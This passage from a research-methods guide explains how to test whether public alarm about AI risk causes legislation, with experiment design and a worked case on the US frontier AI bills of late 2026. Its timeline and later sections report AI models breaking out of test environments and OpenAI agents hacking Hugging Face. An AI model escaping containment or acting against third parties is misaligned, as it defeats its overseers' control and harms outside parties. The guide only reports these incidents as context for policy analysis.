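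Researchers would also struggle to find weeks with little AI news in 2026. The coin toss would still prevent bias, since surprise news is equally likely to fall in either week, but big unrelated stories would make the results noisier. In weeks full of AI news, three more articles from small outlets would also be a much smaller share of the coverage.

### What a survey of legislators adds

Researchers can survey legislators instead of tracking their behaviour, but few legislators respond. In December 2021, Schiff and Schiff followed up their experiment by inviting 7,355 state legislators to take a survey on AI, and 129 (less than 2 percent) took part. *How New Issues Become Polarized* reports the results. Republicans made up 65 percent of respondents but only 54 percent of all state legislators, and no one from California or Texas responded. Respondents may also be more interested in AI than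 their colleagues.

The parties agreed on general questions and disagreed about particular rules and uses.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of police use of AI outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |

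With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the margin of error on the first gap is around ±16 points. The survey could therefore have missed a 20-point difference between the parties on AI's risks.

The same paper's evidence that partisanship was growing comes from debates over bills, since a single survey can't show change over time. In 2019 both parties in Illinois backed a law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, a group of Republicans voted against an amendment that made some employers report applicants' race. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote after a debate about racial discrimination. The trend was not uniform, since a Colorado bill on facial recognition won some Republican support the following year.

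Schiff and Schiff's finding that ethical framing appealed equally to both parties needs retesting, because their emails went out when many legislators had no settled party position on AI to follow. A Republican office that in 2021 clicked on a story about a wrongful arrest might delete the same email today.

### Designing an experiment on AI warnings

A usable experiment on AI risk talk would combine Schiff and Schiff's large sample with an outcome closer to law, as in Zelizer's study.

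The sample should be every state legislator whose chamber is in session, not just those who volunteer or already care about AI. Researchers should balance the groups by party and chamber before randomising. They also need to decide how to handle leaders, who often determine which bills get a vote. Zelizer excluded party leaders, and Camp and colleagues left out a handful whom the lobbyist had to contact anyway. But a message that has no effect on ordinary members might still matter if it persuades a committee chair, and an average over all legislators would hide that effect.

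One organisation should send all the messages, so that differences between senders can't explain the result. Four messages of equal length would allow several useful comparisons:

- a warning about loss of control over AI
- a warning about a present harm, such as chatbots that endanger children
- a neutral briefing on AI
- a briefing on an unrelated subject

Comparing either warning with the neutral briefing would show the effect of the warning's framing, while comparing the neutral briefing with the unrelated one would show the effect of mentioning AI at all.

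#### Assignment and spillover

Researchers should assign whole offices, because aides often read the email and brief the legislator. Members who share staff should receive the same message.

Offices also talk to each other. Suppose that, without any messages, 8 percent of legislators would cosponsor a strict AI bill. A warning raises this to 13 percent among those who receive it and 10 percent among colleagues who hear about it from them. Comparing the two groups would give an effect of 3 points, although the warning raised support among its recipients by 5.

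To measure both effects, the researcher can randomly choose chambers, then randomly choose which offices to treat within them. The difference between the untreated offices in those chambers and the offices in untouched chambers is the 2 points of spillover. This works only if chambers don't influence each other, so the researcher should assign a state's two chambers as a unit if their members work closely together.

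Detecting spillover after the fact is difficult. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed Butler and Nickerson's experiment and reported that the total effect was twice as large once he allowed for legislators sharing information. In 2016 he corrected a coding error that had treated all legislators as equally close in ideology. The corrected figures did not provide enough evidence of spillover.

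#### Outcome and sample size

The main outcome should be an official act that appears in public records, such as sponsoring a bill, cosponsoring one or offering an amendment. Researchers can measure these acts even if few legislators reply. They should also code each act by whether it would make the rules stricter or looser. Clicks are worth recording too, since they show whether anyone read the message.

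Assigning whole chambers avoids spillover between colleagues but requires a much larger sample. The country's roughly 7,400 state legislators sit in 99 chambers, or about 75 in each. If the outcomes of members of the same chamber have a correlation of 0.05, the required sample grows by a factor of:

> 1 + (75 − 1) × 0.05 = 4.7

The table shows how many legislators in total are needed to compare two messages with an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, the same chance as in the competing-news design.

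| Rise in the share who cosponsor | Assigned by office | Assigned by chamber |
|---|---|---|
| From 8% to 13% | 1,200 | 5,500 |
| From 8% to 10% | 6,400 | 30,000 |

Researchers could detect an effect as large as Zelizer's whether they assigned treatment by office or by chamber. Detecting an effect of 2 points would require most of the country's state legislators if they assigned it by office, and four times as many as there are if they assigned it by chamber. Emails are likely to have smaller effects than personal briefings, so a researcher with a limited budget may learn more by briefing 1,200 legislators in person than by emailing every state legislator. The experiment would still estimate only the effect on cosponsorship, not on whether bills advance. In Zelizer's study, only six of the 16 bills reached the floor, and most of the others failed because of their cost.

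#### Ethics and consent

Experiments on officials often go ahead without their consent, because asking legislators beforehand would tell them they were being studied, and most would probably not reply. Columbia University's review board approved the experiments by Camp and colleagues as posing minimal risk, under rules that exempt some research on public officials.

An exemption doesn't settle whether an experiment is acceptable. Blackwood (2023), in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*, describes an experiment in which Cornell researchers sent more than 32,000 messages to about 7,000 state legislators to see whether the language model GPT-3 could write convincing constituent letters. Legislators' offices answered 15.4 percent of the AI-written messages and 17.3 percent of those written by people. They sent around 5,000 replies in total, which took time they could have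 spent on real constituents.

A study of AI warnings can avoid this by working with a real organisation that sends accurate material under its own name. The researchers should randomise only which legislators receive the material first, and the others should get it once the outcomes have been recorded. The researchers should then tell all the offices about the experiment.

Even with these precautions, the main difficulty is that an experiment able to show an effect on law might change a law. If a vote is close, a random draw could decide rules for millions of people who never agreed to take part. Researchers can reduce this risk by leaving out bills likely to pass or fail by a few votes, but those are the bills on which a warning is most likely to make a difference.

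## A worked case: the US frontier AI bills of late 2026

By early December 2026, members of Congress had published three serious proposals to regulate *frontier* AI, meaning the most capable models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, wrote that politicians' vague statements had turned into concrete bill text within a few months. Those months began with a surge of public attention to AI risk after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which the Center for AI Safety described in its September newsletter, *AISN #81*. It is tempting to conclude that the surge produced the bills. Hashim and colleagues did not say so, but the claim makes a good test. It can be stated like this:

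> The public alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 caused members of Congress to publish the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft by 4 December. Without the alarm, they would have published them later, in a weaker form or not at all. This comparison assumes that the summer's incidents, the model releases and the members' earlier plans would have been the same.

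The November elections are not on the list of things that stay the same, because the alarm may have changed some votes.

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Form on 4 December | Main difference from the others |
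|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Revision of a July bill | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Bill announced on 3 December | Developers need approval before releasing a model |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and the government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

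### The timeline

The table starts in June, before the resignation, to include anything that was already under way. It lists elections under legislative steps because they determine who writes the laws.

| 2026 | Talk | Lobbying and spending | Incidents and releases | Officials' and executives' own statements | Legislative steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | | Advertisements urge Trahan to protect state AI laws | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | House Democrats discuss AI policies for a future majority | Draft of the Great American AI Act |
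| July | Data-centre protests | | OpenAI and Anthropic models break out of tests | Over 1,300 AI company staff, including chief executives, ask for tools to slow AI development | 23 July: FRONTIER Act introduced |
| August | | | | 4 August: Schiff and other senators criticise the government's model reviews | 24 August: a cosponsor seeks new FRONTIER language on containing models |
| 1–7 September | | | 3 September: GPT-6 Astra. 4 September: news of another OpenAI breakout | | Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announce a ban on superintelligence |
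| 8–13 September | 8 September: Coxon resigns | | 9 September: Anthropic discloses a fourth incident | 13 September: Schiff calls on Congress to act | |
| 14–30 September | | 16 September: advocacy groups write to the Senate | Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 September: White House safety accord | 14 September: Senate returns from recess. 16 September: Trahan and Beyer press House leaders |
| October | Fears of AI-driven hacking | Super PACs spend on the elections | | A House committee chairman backs a "kill switch" for AI | Democrats publish many AI proposals |
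| 1–17 November | Alarm about AI speeding up its own development | | | | 3 November: Democrats win Congress, and voters oppose data centres in local ballots |
| 18–30 November | The same alarm continues | | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are out by the end of the month | 30 November: Anthropic says it has delayed training | 19 November: revised FRONTIER summary and SAFE outline |
| 1–4 December | | | | 1 December: Trahan credits voters | 3 December: MONITOR Act. SAFE discussion draft |

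The attention shock was large. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views a day later, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). But some of the events are hard to assign to a single category. The OECD's incident monitor, for example, lists the resignation itself under the title *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), so a researcher who controlled for that monitor's count would be controlling partly for the talk.

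The advocacy groups' letter of 16 September is both talk and lobbying. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signatories cited the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts". They asked for binding government standards, independent evaluations, and federal rules that states could exceed. The SAFE AI Act later included binding standards, and all three proposals left room for stronger state laws. The resemblance could mean that the letter influenced the bills, or that its signatories already knew what sympathetic members of Congress were planning.

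The lobbying column is nearly empty after September because reports for the last quarter of 2026 are not due until 20 January 2027. Nobody can yet control, even roughly, for lobbying on the November and December texts.

Anthropic's delay was a company decision, not a policy outcome. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The announcement came 11 days after the FRONTIER summary and the SAFE outline, so it can't have caused either. It came three days before the MONITOR Act, probably too late to shape the text, though Schiff could have chosen the bill's date because of it.

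The delay could still be an effect of the alarm. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) relayed a report that some Anthropic employees had asked whether the company should stop training better models, and that Amodei had rejected the idea. The delay could also be a response to the SAFE outline, if Anthropic expected the government to limit the pace of development anyway. A study of laws passed in 2027 would have to consider that the delay may have mediated the effects of the autumn's talk and may confound estimates of the effects of later talk.

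### The FRONTIER Act before and after September

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from early June. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as a separate bill on 23 July, with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That was almost seven weeks before the resignation, so the alarm did not produce the bill.

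The July text was already fairly strong. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the text let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Breaking an order could cost a developer up to $10 million per violation per day.

Trahan published a summary of the revised act on 19 November. Hashim and colleagues identified two important changes, a federal minimum that states could exceed and a new category of catastrophic risk from *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI autonomously trains a more powerful successor. Obernolte had not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan said the two were still talking.

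Lawmakers had begun narrowing the bill's override of state AI laws before September. The June draft would have overridden those laws broadly. Roll Call (2026) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation was running advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. By July, the bill blocked only new state rules on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan noted that this change had won over the consumer group Public Knowledge. The November version removed the remaining block. The alarm may have sped up that removal, but it can't explain the narrowing that had already happened by July.

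The new risk category has several possible sources. Coxon had warned about a race towards self-improving systems, as had AI company employees in their July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. By 1 September the Office of Rep. George Whitesides had published details of a bill to monitor AI self-improvement that "responds directly" to that statement. This is much better evidence that talk influenced a bill than any available for Coxon, because the sponsor names the statement. Hashim and colleagues also traced a new wave of fear in November to a report that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research. That report came much closer in time to the revision than the resignation did.

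Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, gave the credit to voters, who she argued had backed AI guardrails in the midterms. The explanation is plausible, though a Democratic politician has an obvious reason to offer it a month after her party won. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily with them.

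The election is partly a mediator, since the alarm may have made some of those voters care about AI. However, the poll combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity bills, water use and pollution. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes nationwide July protests against them. On election day, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. Much of the public anger about AI therefore had little to do with Coxon's warning.

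### Schiff's plans for the MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff of California, who has no connection to the researcher who studied Congress's tweets, introduced the MONITOR Act 86 days after the resignation. Five days after the resignation, Schiff (2026) had urged Congress in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* to heed the week's "news and warnings", and had mentioned researchers losing control of AI agents.

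The same post contains evidence against the claim. Schiff wrote that he had been hearing about the existential threat "for years" and was already working on many more proposals. In August, he had also joined a letter from five Democratic senators about how the government was reviewing new models, which the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) announced. The letter, the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), said that a rigorous process "requires a statutory framework."

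The MONITOR Act fits that request closely. Hashim and colleagues said its licensing system in effect formalised the Trump administration's existing approach, which grew out of the federal actions of June 2026. Senators had also proposed mandatory review before. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have made developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before release.

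We therefore can't tell from Schiff's own account of his reasons whether the September warnings led him to write the bill or gave him a good moment to promote one he already wanted.

### The SAFE AI Act and its sponsors' reasons

The SAFE AI Act is the best case for the claim, because no earlier version of it is known. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November, ten weeks after the resignation, which is enough time to write one. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that Trahan and Obernolte took only seven weeks to turn part of a discussion draft into the FRONTIER Act.

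The three sponsors gave different reasons for the legislation in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, and none of them named Coxon. Beyer cited "recent AI incidents and the growing chorus of warnings from experts". Jacobs cited models that had escaped test environments and hacked other companies, but did not mention warnings. Maloy, the only Republican, mentioned neither incidents nor warnings and said that companies should show they had done their homework.

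The draft's contents suggest that both incidents and warnings mattered. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, which matches the warnings about self-improvement. But the July statement and the November reports also concerned self-improvement, so this match doesn't show that the September alarm in particular had an effect.

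### Bills that the alarm should not affect

In the newspaper series example, bills on road repair served as a placebo test. AI bills on subjects far from Coxon's warning, such as fraud or hiring software, could serve the same purpose here, as a *negative-control outcome*. The end of the Senate's recess and an approaching election could increase all kinds of AI bills, while the alarm should mainly increase those on frontier AI.

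Suppose, with invented numbers, that members introduced 6 frontier bills and 20 unrelated AI bills in the 87 days before 8 September, then 15 frontier bills and 30 unrelated AI bills in the 87 days starting on that date.

| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated AI bills | 20 | 30 | 50% |
| Frontier AI bills | 6 | 15 | 150% |

If frontier bills had also grown by 50 percent, there would have been nine, so six of the 15 remain unexplained. The alarm could account for those six, but so could the model breakouts, because they also concern frontier AI and not hiring software, and the check removes only causes that affect both kinds of bill.

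The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) has useful categories for this comparison, including the use of AI in employment and restrictions on developers. But the August edition came out before the resignation and covers only selected bills, so a researcher should use its categories to sort every AI bill in Congress's own records.

The evidence so far points to the election. Lau and colleagues describe a tracker of investigations that lawmakers have promised for the new Congress, which covers AI companies, surveillance, the satellite service Starlink and the Federal Communications Commission. In the first week of December, both chambers also questioned Nvidia's chief executive about whether the company's chips had been diverted to China. A new majority that wants to investigate the technology industry can explain the interest in satellites and smuggled chips, which Coxon's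 warning can't. This is only a rough check, because nobody has compared the number of promises with the number made before an ordinary change of majority.

### Statements that should come before bills

If the alarm changed what legislators did, the change should have appeared first in acts that take little time, such as statements, letters and new cosponsors. If a bill came three months after a warning with no such signs in between, it would be hard to attribute the bill to the warning.

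The claim passes this check. Schiff, Trahan and Beyer are the main sponsors of the three proposals. Schiff wrote his post within five days, and within eight days Trahan and Beyer were leading a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). By contrast, on 4 September Irwin (2026) had reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that politicians were busy with other things.

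That quiet was partly because the Senate was away until 14 September, and other work had continued. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported on 24 August that one of the bill's cosponsors wanted a committee to take it up in September, citing the Hugging Face incident. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill within a week. The resignation had come only two days earlier, so work on that bill had probably begun before it.

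Cosponsors would be a better test than statements, because joining a bill is an official act with a date. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors in a record from 9 September. A researcher could count how many more joined by the end of the month and compare that number with the increase for other bills before the same committee.

### Moving the resignation to June

Another placebo test gives the resignation a *false event date*, three months too early.

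The real window, from 8 September to 4 December, lasts 87 days. A false resignation on 8 June gives a window of the same length that ends on 3 September, before the real one. Members introduced at least three relevant bills on a single day in that window, 23 July:

- the FRONTIER Act
- the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their models down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026))
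- a bill to help companies and researchers share information about security threats, which Schiff co-sponsored (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026))

Whitesides's bill on self-improvement had also appeared by 1 September. Someone who believed the false resignation was real could have credited it with four bills, so a cluster of frontier AI bills in the autumn is weak evidence that the real resignation mattered.

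The test looks different if the outcome is how strict the bills are. None of those four bills would have let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, as the SAFE AI Act would. But the strictest proposal, which Sanders and Casar had announced by 4 September, came just before the resignation. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported on 23 September that the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet department for AI. Dating the bill by its unveiling instead of its announcement would place it two weeks after Coxon's post.

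July is also an imperfect comparison because it had its own shocks, the breakouts and the employees' statement. A fuller test would use every possible start date since early 2025 and measure how often the following 87 days had as many strict proposals as the autumn of 2026.

An even earlier date is defensible. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) described a "remarkable shift" in AI policy discussion since April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. On that account, the September alarm came five months into the shift.

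### The largest and smallest effects the evidence allows

*Bounds* are the largest and smallest effects compatible with the evidence. They are useful here because the evidence can't support a single estimate.

If the alarm did not hinder any of the proposals, it produced between zero and three of them. The July bill lowers the upper bound to two, plus the November changes to the FRONTIER Act. The lower bound stays at zero because the breakouts, the election and the sponsors' earlier plans might have been enough to produce the other two.

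To narrow this range, a researcher has to judge how likely each proposal was to appear by 4 December without the alarm. The ranges below are judgements based on the evidence above, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

| Proposal | Chance that it would have appeared anyway | Chance that it needed the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, in some form | 100% | 0% |
| MONITOR Act | 60–95% | 5–40% |
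| SAFE AI Act | 40–90% | 10–60% |

The last column adds up to an expected 0.15 to 1 proposals that would not have appeared without the alarm, far fewer than three.

The alarm could also have made a law less likely. The FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors in July, but its Republican co-leader was missing from the November version. If the alarm encouraged Trahan to drop the limits on state laws, and she lost Republican support as a result, then the alarm made the bill stricter but harder to pass. The election is another possible explanation, because a party about to control both chambers has less need to compromise.

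### A verdict for each proposal

| Proposal | Did the alarm produce it? | Strongest rival explanation | Evidence that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No for the bill; possibly for the November changes | The campaign to protect state laws, followed by the election | Dated drafts from July to November |
| MONITOR Act | Unlikely, though it may have come sooner or been stricter | Schiff's existing wish to put model reviews into law | The first request to the Senate's legislative drafting office |
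| SAFE AI Act | Possible, and it probably contributed | The summer's model breakouts | The first outline, and the sponsors' emails and calendars from July onwards |

If a FRONTIER draft from August already let states go further than federal law, the alarm can't have caused that change. If the language first appeared in mid-September, the case that the alarm caused it would be much stronger. The same applies to Schiff's drafting request. A July outline of the SAFE AI Act would nearly refute the claim that the alarm led to the bill, while a September email proposing the bill because of Coxon's post would nearly prove it. Congressional offices don't have to release such documents, so interviewing the staff who wrote the bills may be the most realistic way to get the dates.

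The rival causes all acted on the same few members within a few months. For the two Democratic proposals, the election is the hardest to separate from the alarm. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported in June that a House Democratic panel was already considering AI policies for a new majority, and Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, described a rush of Democratic proposals in October as preparation for winning a majority. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 expires and must be reintroduced, so a bill published in December is largely an attempt to shape the next Congress's agenda. The election explains the SAFE AI Act less well, because that bill has a Republican sponsor.

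### A checklist for other claims

1. Does the claim name the talk, the official act and the date of each?
2. Did a draft, an announcement or a similar bill exist before the talk began?
3. Which clauses changed afterwards, and did they make the rules stricter?
4. What did the sponsors say had moved them, and did they have a reason to say it?
5. Which incidents, model releases, elections and recesses fell in the same weeks?
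6. Did bills that the talk should not affect increase as well?
7. Did statements and cosponsorships change before the bills did?
8. Does a false date give a similar result?
9. What are the largest and smallest effects the evidence allows?
10. Which document would change the answer, and has anyone asked for it?

A draft of the bill that predates the talk refutes the claim that the talk created the bill, but not the claim that the talk changed it. If no document could change the conclusion, the claim is not yet testable.
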